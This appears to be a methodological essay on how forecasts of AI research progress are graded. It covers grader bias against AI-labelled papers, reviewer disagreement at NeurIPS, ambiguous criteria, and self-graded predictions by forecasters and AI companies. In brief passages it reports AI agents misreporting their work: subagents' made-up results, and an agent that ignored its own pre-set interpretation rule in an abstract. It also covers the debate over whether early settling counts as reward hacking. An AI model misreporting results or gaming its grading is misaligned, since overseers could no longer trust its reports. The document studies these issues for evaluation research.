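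A collection of intervals permits a stronger check. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) examined the responses in *AI forecasting retrospective* while all the questions were still open. One question was what share of the participants in a major programming contest the best available AI system would beat. No possible answer fell within more than half of the readers' ranges, so at most half of the readers can turn out to be right.

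If Carlini's readers were calibrated, about 90% of their ranges should contain the truth on average. Other questions could offset a shortfall on one question, but only slightly, since at most 100% of the ranges on any question can contain the truth. Carlini reports that the ranges were too narrow on every question, so nothing offset the shortfalls. He could therefore conclude that his readers were overconfident as a group, but not which of them were, or whether they expected too much or too little of AI. Any reader could have avoided this criticism by answering "between 0% and 100%", but ranges that wide are easy to get right and may not be worth much.

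Overconfidence of this kind isn't universal. The AI Digest's respondents gave 80% intervals that contained close to 80% of the outcomes. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the 2016 researchers' 90% intervals had failed only once, on the video game Angry Birds, and calls their accuracy "mind-boggling". But many of those intervals extended years into the future, and a milestone that hasn't arrived can't count as a miss until its interval ends. Most of the milestones the researchers expected too soon therefore couldn't have counted as misses yet.

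## Does it matter that graders know the work is an AI's?

Unlike luck, bias in the verdicts does not average out over enough forecasts. If graders mark each paper down by half a point because an AI wrote it, everyone who forecast good papers will look overconfident, however many papers are graded.

Knowing that an AI did the work could bias a grader's verdict. So could knowing their own solution to the same problem, or knowing which forecast the verdict will confirm. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. All the graders knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and all had already answered the questions themselves. Some also had a forecast or a public position at stake.

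### What the shadow evaluators knew

An AI label can raise a grade as well as lower it. Both original authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. Yet the agent's paper on personas had 16 references, compared with 52 in the original study, and its paper on TabPFN had 36, compared with 69. A reviewer who thought a human had written these papers might have been less impressed. The label may have helped the agents meet the survey's moderate bar even if it hurt their overall scores.

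Graders who have already solved a problem may also prefer answers like their own, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study did. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, said in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper", an objection no outside reviewer could have made, and that he wouldn't put this in a review. The original authors also have a professional interest in the result, since their months of work would look less impressive if an agent could match it in six days.

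However, the main complaints about the TabPFN paper didn't depend on the reviewer's own solution. The agent was asked for an alarm that relied on the special properties of these models, but it recommended one that would work with any model. Viet Nguyen's experience even counted in the agent's favour on one point, because he confirmed that the internal signals it had tried don't work.

Kirgis and colleagues' list of contributions confirms that Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris had also forecast the verdict. If a respondent gave acceptance a probability p, their squared error is lower by 1 − 2p if the paper is rejected than if it is accepted. The difference is 0.8 for someone who said 10% and zero for someone who said 50%, while someone who said 95% does much better if the paper is accepted. Kirgis and colleagues published only the totals for each answer, so outsiders can't tell which verdict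 would have given Africa or Voudouris a better score. Their incentive to favor that verdict was probably weak, since nobody was going to publish their individual scores.

Stephan Rabanser coauthored the original TabPFN study, reviewed the agents' work, and belonged to the core team that ran the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, though they don't say whether Rabanser is one of them. A rejection fits that view better than an acceptance. Rabanser's influence on the verdict was probably limited, because Nguyen drafted the TabPFN review and was neither on the core team nor among the survey's respondents.

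In early 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would consistently earn A's on his exams before 2029. He wrote the questions, knew when he was marking an AI's answers, and stood to lose money if the AI did well. Within months he gave GPT-4 an A. One exam could not settle the bet, but the grade is credible because it went against his interest. A B would have helped his side of the bet, so readers would have had to mark the exam themselves to know whether to believe him.

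### What an AI label does to a score

Nobody seems to have measured whether a statement about AI use changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) write in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that they know of no such study. Their own experiment tests the effect on AI reviewers.

The ICLR conference now requires each paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the text of that section. One version said the authors had used no AI. Others described help with writing, coding or research. The "agent" version said AI had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. The "AI author" version said AI had done everything. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers on ICLR's scale, which runs from 0 to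 10 in steps of two.

Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research made no significant difference to the ratings. The table shows the average change in rating, compared with the "no AI" version, for the two stronger statements. Most of the reviewers rated the papers both with and without writing a review first. Jev is a model that doesn't write reviews. It returns a probability for each possible rating, so the table gives the change in its most likely rating.

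| AI reviewer | "Agent", rating only | "Agent", after a written review | "AI author", rating only | "AI author", after a written review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | n/a | −2.42 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
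| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

All six reviewers penalised the "AI author" statement significantly, and Jev, Sonnet and Argon also penalised the "agent" statement. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off more than two levels for an AI author when it gave only a rating, but about a quarter of a level when it wrote a review first. The AI's role may not explain the whole penalty, because the "AI author" statement was also the only one describing AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content.

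Leysen and colleagues cite two similar experiments with human readers of news. In one, a line saying that AI tools had helped to create an article slightly lowered readers' ratings. In the other, readers viewed headlines labeled "AI-generated" less favorably mainly when they took the label to mean full automation. Graders in a shadow evaluation know that the work was almost fully automated, so the larger penalty may apply to them.

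The closest experiment with scientific text points the other way. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts of research papers. Each abstract had one version written by its human authors, one written by a language model, and one edited by a model. The researchers randomly chose some readers to be told who wrote each version and asked the others to guess. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, the readers who were told rated all three versions higher. But the readers who had to guess were already thinking about AI, so the experiment doesn't show how a label affects someone who suspects nothing. It may show that readers rate a text lower when they are unsure who wrote it than when they know.

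There is some evidence from peer review, where papers weren't labeled as AI-written. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used word frequencies to detect AI-assisted text in ICLR papers and reviews from 2024 and 2025. In reviews without detected AI text, AI-assisted papers scored an average of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. Weaker papers were more likely to contain AI text, so this gap can't be read as a penalty for using AI. Akpinar and colleagues also describe a survey of reviewers in human-computer interaction, who found work less credible when they suspected an AI had written it, but were often wrong about which work was AI-written.

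### Was the bias large enough to change the verdicts?

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better if the reviewers hadn't known the papers were by AI agents. But they argue that the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality", and point out that they have released their materials so that other experts can judge.

The scores support the first part of this defence. The papers scored 2 and 1, two and three points short of a borderline accept, so bias could have hidden an acceptable paper only if it had lowered their scores by that much. In Leysen and colleagues' experiment, where each level is two rating points, only Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash took off more than one level for any statement. No reviewer took off more than about a quarter of a level after writing a review, and Africa and Nguyen wrote long reviews. Human experts may react more strongly than AI reviewers, but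 a three-level penalty would be extraordinary.

The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished papers and a review form, raised many of the same objections as Africa and Nguyen. Its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than theirs. This is only modest support for the human verdicts, because the AI reviewer never accepted any draft and may reject papers regardless of their quality.

Despite the offer to let others judge, outside experts could regrade only the Personas paper, not the TabPFN one. The original TabPFN study was still unpublished when the evaluation came out, so Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question. The withheld paper had received the lower score, and a member of the core team had helped to review it.

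The defence will become less convincing as agents improve. Suppose that reviewers' scores for a paper vary around its true quality with a standard deviation of one level, that a paper needs at least 3.5 to count as a borderline accept, and that knowing an AI wrote it costs half a level:

| True quality | Chance of acceptance without the penalty | Chance with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
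| 2.5 | 16% | 7% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 31% |

The same penalty barely changes a very poor paper's chance of acceptance, but it lowers the chance by 19 percentage points for a paper at the threshold. If a forecaster correctly judged a set of papers to be at the threshold and gave each a 50% chance, only 31% would be accepted. No calibration test could distinguish the graders' bias from ordinary overconfidence in the forecaster, however many papers it covered.

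Leysen and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers. They added the "agent" statement to one accepted paper at a time and compared the result with a second review of the unchanged paper, since AI reviewers are inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had lowered its ratings by only 0.19 points on average, about a tenth of a level. But when it gave ratings without reviews, the statement raised the share of accepted papers it rejected by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 33). Many papers were tied or close to the cutoff, so a small drop in rating was enough to get them rejected.

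If graders mark down every AI paper by the same amount, the ranking of agents doesn't change, so the penalty does no harm to forecasts of which agent will do best. It does harm forecasts of when an agent will reach a human standard, which include most timeline forecasts about AI research.

### Blinded comparisons of human and AI research

The obvious remedy is to hide from graders who did the work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas blind. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

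The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. As in the shadow evaluations, how promising an idea looked was a poor guide to the finished research. Both rounds of review were blind, so bias about who had the idea is unlikely to explain the reversal.

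A more recent study, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), compared human and AI research plans for eight projects devised by human experts. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek (mid-2025 versions) each wrote one too. Four of the study's co-authors graded all 32 plans without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, the human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51.

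Despite this near-tie, results varied widely between projects. The graders preferred the human plan in five of the eight, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was thin. The human plan for one project, on black holes and gravitational waves, scored only 2.4. Different students, or the same students with more time, could have clearly beaten the AI. The plans were also far shorter than a real grant proposal, and humans supplied all the underlying ideas, so the study shows only that AI could turn a given idea into a short plan about as well as these researchers did.

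Replacing the human graders with AI would introduce a different bias. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave the human plans about the same scores as the human graders did, but scored the AI plans almost a full point higher than the human graders did. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), human judges compared 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had strongly preferred the AI-written paper. The judges chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. These results and those on disclosure suggest that AI graders tend to give AI writing higher scores, but to mark it down when told that an AI wrote it.

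### Do blind graders recognise AI writing anyway?

Blinding fails if graders can tell who wrote the work. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by using one template for all the plans and having ChatGPT correct the grammar of the human ones. Their graders still identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human plans correctly. The best grader was right 88% of the time and the worst 59%.

The blinded graders attributed 79% of the AI plans and 28% of the human plans to an AI, a difference of 51 percentage points. With accurate labels on every plan, the difference would have been 100 points. If believing that an AI wrote a plan lowers its score by the same amount whether the grader was told or guessed, blinding removed only about half of the bias. It may have removed even less, because the graders had to guess who wrote each plan before scoring it, which made them think about authorship.

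Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment could not reliably identify AI-written abstracts, although they were confident they could. Full papers may be much easier to recognise. The Personas agent's paper was dense and heavily hedged, and its main text had no visualisations of results, whereas the original study had 15.

An editor could make AI authorship less obvious by fixing the prose and adding charts, but some signs of it are also faults in the work. Liu and colleagues' graders suspected AI when a plan had an unrealistic timeline or irrelevant methods. Fixing those faults would improve the plan, so graders would be judging the editor's work as well as the AI's.

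Having a human write or edit the text hides the source more thoroughly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, humans wrote all the final papers, so the writing couldn't reveal which ideas came from an AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), experts edited abstracts from human and AI sources before other experts reviewed them blind. The reviewers' decisions to accept or reject didn't depend on the source. This method works for testing ideas or first drafts, but not for testing whether an agent can produce a whole paper by itself.

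### A design that keeps the experts

Blind review usually means not using the original authors as graders. Kirgis and colleagues chose them because they had spent months on the exact question, while a conference reviewer with a few hours might not be able to tell whether a finding is correct or new. Although the authors can't forget their own solution, they can grade a competing one without knowing whether it came from an AI.

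A future shadow evaluation could work as follows:

1. For each unpublished question, the organisers give the same time and budget to an agent and to human researchers outside the original team. The humans should be paid well enough to make a serious attempt, since a weak human plan made AI look good in Liu and colleagues' study.
2. An editor puts all the papers into the same format without changing their content.
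3. Two of the original authors grade every paper separately. One copy says that an AI wrote the paper and the other says that a human did, and a random draw decides which author gets which copy.
4. The organisers subtract the score of the "human" copy from the score of the "AI" copy, and average the differences over all papers.

The average difference estimates the effect of the label. Comparing each paper with itself cancels out its quality, and the random draw keeps one author's strictness from looking like a label effect. The human papers also show how harshly these graders judge people's work, which the existing shadow evaluations can't show.

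Half of the labels in this design are false. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), an experiment on literary style with 556 participants, also used false labels, along with correct labels and no labels. Comparing only true labels with no labels would avoid deceiving graders, but it works badly if they can recognise AI writing. If they already attribute 79% of unlabelled AI papers to an AI, a true label changes their belief about only the remaining 21%, and the experiment would detect about a fifth of the real effect. False labels avoid this problem as long as graders believe them. Graders should agree beforehand that some labels may be wrong, which is fairer to them but will make some of them ignore the labels.

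The main obstacle to measuring this effect is the number of papers required. Suppose each grader's scores have a standard deviation of one level, so the difference between two graders has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Detecting a half-level penalty with 80% power would then take about (2.8 × 1.4 / 0.5)², or roughly 60 papers, each graded by two experts. With only two papers, the standard error would be a full level. It would be easier to measure the effect once with ordinary reviewers and existing papers, as Leysen and colleagues suggest, and use the result to judge how far to trust verdicts near the threshold. Original authors might react differently from ordinary reviewers, so the estimate would be rough but still useful.

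Conflicts of interest between forecasting and grading take almost no effort to avoid. Organisers can choose graders who haven't made forecasts and keep everyone else's forecasts sealed until the grades are in. If a grader must also be a forecaster, publishing their forecast next to the grade would let readers see which verdict favoured the grader.

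## How much does the verdict depend on who grades?

Unbiased graders can still disagree. If one expert would accept an AI's paper and an equally qualified expert would reject it, the outcome in a calibration dataset depends on which of them the organisers asked. NeurIPS has measured how often reviewers disagree like this about human-written papers by reviewing some of its submissions twice.

### Two committees for the same paper

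In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review about 10% of the submissions, chosen at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 of these papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each selected paper and split them at random between two copies (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The reviewers didn't know that a second copy existed.

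| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly because they rejected the same ones. If one committee accepted a paper, the other had only about an even chance of accepting it too.

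Some of these disagreements were mild. After the 2021 decisions, the chairs asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers about the disagreements. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Senior reviewers had also marked some decisions as ones they would be willing to change. If we make those changes wherever they would produce agreement, the disagreement rate drops from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

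Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. They also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores were associated with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones, though citations are only a rough measure of a paper's worth.

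Acceptances are less reliable than rejections, and a milestone such as "an AI writes a paper good enough for a leading conference" is reached by an acceptance. If ACL reviewers are about as consistent as NeurIPS reviewers, a second committee might well have rejected Zochi's paper. The clear rejections in the shadow evaluations are probably more dependable, but nobody has measured how often such expert authors agree with one another, because each paper got a single review, drafted by one lead author.

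Duplicating 10% of the submissions to measure disagreement this way added about 10% to the 2021 committee's work. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tries to estimate the disagreement without duplicate reviews, using the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang uses a statistical model to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper, then simulates two committees for each paper. The two committees disagree an estimated 20% to 25% of the time.

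Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment. Excluding withdrawn papers, the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and the simulated ones on 21.9%, so the method seems to make reviewers look more consistent than they are. One likely reason is that the data contain only final scores, which reviewers could revise after reading one another's comments. In the model, the resulting agreement counts as evidence about the paper. Huang describes the main numbers as exploratory. For anyone who wants to use a conference's decisions on AI-written papers as outcomes, they still give a quick first estimate of how noisy its decisions are.

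### What noisy verdicts do to a calibration record

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, and 90 of them happen. If the graders get a random 10% of their verdicts wrong, they will mark 81 of the 90 events that happened as having happened, plus one of the 10 that didn't. The total is 82 instead of 90, so the forecaster looks overconfident.

In general, if graders flip a share e of the verdicts, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a probability p will appear to happen with frequency

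e + (1 − 2e)p

The NeurIPS results suggest that 10% is a reasonable value for e, or even a little low. If every paper had one correct verdict and each committee independently got it wrong with probability e, the committees would disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). This matches the observed 23% when e is about 13%.

| Stated probability | Recorded frequency, 10% of verdicts flipped | Recorded frequency, 13% flipped |
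|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 30% | 34% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 80% |

Real errors are less evenly spread than in this model. Committees rarely accept a terrible paper, and many borderline papers may have no correct verdict. The model is useful mainly for showing the direction of the effect, which pulls every recorded frequency towards 50%.

This pull gives better scores to forecasters who hedge. With 10% of verdicts flipped, a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score at 90% rises from 0.09 to 0.154. Somebody who said 82% for the same events would get a better score, 0.148, even though 82% is further from the true rate. Collecting more forecasts makes the calibrated forecaster more likely to be wrongly judged miscalibrated. With about 130 forecasts at 90%, they would fail the usual calibration test 80% of the time.

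A forecaster can avoid this penalty by predicting the verdict itself, including its noise, but will then rarely be able to make a confident forecast. For someone who saw the first NeurIPS committee's decisions before predicting the second's, the best forecast would be about 49% for a paper the first committee accepted and 15% for one it rejected. Although seeing a full committee's decisions is a large advantage, these forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.155, only slightly better than the 0.176 for someone who knew only the overall acceptance rate.

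Noisy grading doesn't explain every bad record, however. In 2021 the chairs also asked NeurIPS authors how likely their own papers were to be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, but the committees accepted about 26%. Even if 13% of verdicts were flipped, calibrated forecasts of 70% would appear to come true about 65% of the time, so the authors were much too optimistic.

If the error rate e is known, subtracting e from the observed frequency and dividing by 1 − 2e recovers the true frequency. In the example, (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 gives the original 90%. But estimating e requires a second set of grades for at least some of the work. The alternative is to use more graders throughout. If three graders each err 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote errs 2.8% of the time, and the 90% forecaster's observed frequency is 88%. A conference would then need three times as many reviews,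 and a shadow evaluation would need three experts who know the question well and can each spend days on a review.

### Two AI reviewers, five papers

Using several AI reviewers instead costs far less, but two of them can disagree widely. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives an example. An AI agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers, mostly about what satellite data can reveal about land and wetlands. Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon then reviewed each paper twice. They could read the paper and search the web but couldn't see the agent's code or data.

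| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score (1–10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Reviews that judged the paper good enough for a workshop | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10, with 7 "borderline" |
| Reviews that judged it good enough for a top venue's main track | 0 of 10, with 4 "borderline" | 0 of 10 |
| Average gap between two reviews of the same paper | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% chance that each review would judge the paper good enough for a workshop. With Gemini as the grader, the Brier score would be 0.04. With Muse Wonder as the grader, and "borderline" counted as a no, it would be 0.46.

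Gemini and Muse Wonder ranked the papers differently as well as scoring them with different strictness, so subtracting 1.3 points from Gemini's scores would not make the two agree. The paper Gemini rated highest, on the chance that several places will exceed a temperature threshold together, got 6 out of 10 twice. Muse Wonder gave it 4 out of 10 twice, ranked two other papers above it, and recommended rejection in one of the reviews.

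Each model was fairly consistent with itself, which could mislead anyone who measures reliability by running the same reviewer twice. The gap between the models was more than twice as large as the average gap between two reviews by the same model. An organiser who uses AI graders should therefore report agreement across models from different companies, although that wouldn't show which model is right. Fujimura notes that nobody has calibrated these scores against human decisions, and doing so would bring back the expense of human reviewers.

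The grade also depends on what the grader can see. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, had reviewed the first drafts with full access to the agent's records and rerun the analyses. In one case it found that the agent had written down a rule for interpreting its main result before seeing the data, then ignored the rule in the abstract. A reviewer with only the paper would have been unlikely to notice. The agent corrected the abstract before the other two models saw it.

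### Criteria that allow two verdicts

Grader discretion is the room that criteria leave for graders to reach different verdicts on the same facts. Adding graders can average out differences of opinion, but if the criteria have two meanings, a vote only shows which meaning is more popular. Twelve coauthors were surveyed before the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, and several of the survey questions have this ambiguity.

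The review form has no "weak accept", so a grader must decide whether the label means a 4, "borderline accept", or a 5, "accept". Both papers scored too low for this to matter, but it would matter if the next agent's paper scored a 4. If a 4 counted as a weak accept, the respondent who said 95% would be the best forecaster in the group, with a squared error of 0.0025, and the two who said 10% or less would be the worst, with errors of at least 0.81. If only a 5 counted, they would trade places, with an error of 0.90 for the first respondent and at most 0.01 for the other two.

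The survey's moderate bar is harder to apply. An agent could pass if it only had to impress the reviewer, since both authors liked the literature reviews. But the bar literally requires an impressive answer to the research question, and neither agent gave a substantive answer, so a strict grader would fail both papers.

The published reviews leave room for other verdicts. David Africa gave the Personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality, described its results as "novel for the field", and called one of them a significant finding, if only because it went against expectations. A lenient grader could pass that paper. Viet Nguyen was harsher about the TabPFN paper, but he did accept as a "respectable result" that its alarm beat two existing ones on artificial data. A very lenient grader could pass both. The table shows the average squared error for each group of respondents under each verdict:

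| Forecast for the moderate bar | Respondents | Both papers fail | Only Personas passes | Both papers pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or less | 3 | 0.09 or less | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.49 or more |
| 50–60% | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| 70–80% | 3 | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The pessimists win if both papers fail, the five people near the middle win if one passes, and the person who was certain wins if both pass. "Both fail" seems the most natural verdict, because the bar requires an answer to the question. But a ranking of forecasters that depends on this choice is weak evidence of their judgement.

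The coauthors also disagreed about what counts as reward hacking, which usually means getting a high score by exploiting the grading rather than doing the task well. Kirgis and colleagues counted only papers that would trick a reviewer into rewarding an attractive but unsupported result, and found none. Some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Of the eleven people who answered, seven had predicted that the agent would choose or report its results selectively. The other four look right under the narrow definition, but the seven look right if settling too early counts, or if one accepts Africa's complaint about "post hoc choices".

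Similarly, four people predicted that the agent would misreport or lie about an experiment. They were right if the grader counts the subagents' made-up results, but not if the grader considers only the finished papers.

Even the reason the agents failed is open to interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues settled on a lack of creativity and judgement, the most popular prediction, but disclose that some coauthors preferred "epistemic lock-in", or getting stuck on an early belief. Lock-in is at least as close to poor "meta-cognition" (roughly, awareness of one's own thinking), which two other respondents had predicted, as it is to the most popular prediction.

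Most of this would have been easy to prevent. Before the run, the organisers could have specified that a 4 counts as a weak accept, and added a question to the review form about whether the paper met the moderate bar. That would have taken the reviewers a few minutes. Precise criteria can still measure the wrong thing, though. A paper could earn a 4 for reasons unrelated to how soon AI will automate research, and the forecaster would still get credit.

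It is too late to fix the criteria for existing forecasts, but a scorer can still calculate the results under the strictest and most lenient readings, as in the table above, and publish both. This takes little work and no expert time. Sometimes the range between the two results will be too wide to rank the forecasters, and readers should know that.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Discretion is more worrying when the grader made the forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades each one in the next edition as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial is a prediction that was right about the general direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible.

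| Predictions from | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials as misses | Half credit | Partials as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years since 2018 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The team did equally well in both years on the lenient reading, but its success rate fell from 50% to 20% on the strict one. The strict reading is better for a calibration record, because the team promises predictions with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and a partial failed at least one of these conditions. Partials are still informative, since someone who predicts the right trend but the wrong company knows more than someone who gets both wrong.

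The team acknowledges the problem and advises readers to treat its partials with suspicion. It also publishes a reason for every verdict and says it never edits the original wording. These practices take little effort and let any reader regrade the list. The list still isn't a calibration dataset, because the scorecard counts hits without comparing them with stated probabilities. The team says that most of its predictions concern unlikely events. If so, a strict success rate of 48% could be impressive, but readers can't judge that without knowing how likely the events were.

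A bet gives the forecaster a stronger reason to grade generously. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 that an AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms. There were five prompts, one of which asked for digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. The model would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. If the two sides disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

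These criteria are unusually good, but they didn't prevent a dispute. Some models of the time refused to draw people, so the two sides agreed that robots could stand in for them. Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had met the criteria. He conceded that two of the five scenes were wrong, so he needed every detail of the other three to be right. An independent evaluation found that the images weren't good enough. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short when they were tested in January 2024.

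In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, an outside observer gave a newer Google model four out of five, using four images per prompt instead of ten. Alexander dates his definite win to June 2025, with ChatGPT 4o. He wins the bet whichever grading is used, since every date falls within the three years. But a dataset that records when the milestone arrived could list September 2022, late 2024 or June 2025, and these dates span almost the whole three-year forecast.

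Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) named Edwin Chen as the person whom the images had to satisfy. The community of 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance of yes, but the answer was no, for a squared error of 0.81. A grader as easily satisfied as Alexander had been in 2022 would probably have said yes, and the error would have been 0.01. Naming an outside grader removes the forecaster's control over the verdict, but people must then predict the grader's standards as well as the technology.

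Volunteers can replace a single adjudicator for grading a long list of old predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how outside volunteers graded Ray Kurzweil's predictions from a 1999 book. The organiser split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the whole list in a different random order, so that even someone who stopped early would have graded a random sample. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did. Their verdicts were split roughly evenly between right and wrong.

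Volunteers like these are cheap and have less at stake than Kurzweil, but they came from two online forums with a strong interest in the future of technology, so they may share some of his assumptions. Splitting a book into statements also requires judgement. An organiser who turns one successful paragraph into six statements gives it six times the weight. Even an honest grader with no stake in the forecast can change a score noticeably by reconsidering one answer, as happened with the revised Scrabble verdict in the 2016 survey.

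### Companies that judge their own progress

The milestones that matter most to timeline forecasts concern research inside AI companies, which outsiders can see little of. A company often decides what counts as progress, collects the evidence, grades it and chooses whether to announce the result. For example, OpenAI's own decisions settled three of the four questions about its risk levels in the AI Digest's survey of forecasters.

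Kirgis and colleagues describe two recent claims of this kind. In June 2026, Anthropic published a post about AI that helps build its successors. Part of the post's evidence was that Claude succeeded more and more often in "open-ended" sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A language model judged whether each session succeeded. In July, OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had helped train a smaller one and saved the company's researchers several weeks. The claim does not appear in OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety.

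Both claims may well be true, but neither would be a safe way to resolve a forecast. A rising success rate could reflect a better agent, easier requests or a more lenient judge, and two AI judges can differ as widely as Gemini and Muse Wonder did. To claim that a model "saved several weeks", the researchers must estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Such estimates can be wrong, as they were for the programmers in METR's trial, who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

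A company's interests could bias its verdicts in either direction. Announcing that AI now does much of its research may attract investors and staff, but it may also bring stricter safety rules, including ones the company has set for itself. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every company exaggerates.

An outside grader would need access to the model and to records of the work, and even access to the model is hard to get. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, on their two questions because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. They were still trying to arrange access when they published. A company's internal research logs are even more sensitive, since they could show competitors how it trains its models.

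A less demanding arrangement would let the company keep its logs private while giving up some control of the verdict. Before the work starts, the company could publish its definition of success and the share of tasks that must meet it. Outside experts would then grade a random sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, with at least two experts grading each task. They would publish how often they agreed with each other and with the company's own judge. The company would still have to share some confidential information, and the grading would take the experts many days. But forecasters would have an error rate, and could tell whether a jump in the company's figure is larger than the disagreement among the graders.

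## Does accuracy on near milestones say anything about distant ones?

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to automate AI research by 2028, and another doesn't expect it before 2045. Both gave a 60% chance that an AI would pass 80% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2025, and an AI did. Both now have a slightly better track record, but the result doesn't help a reader decide which timeline to believe.

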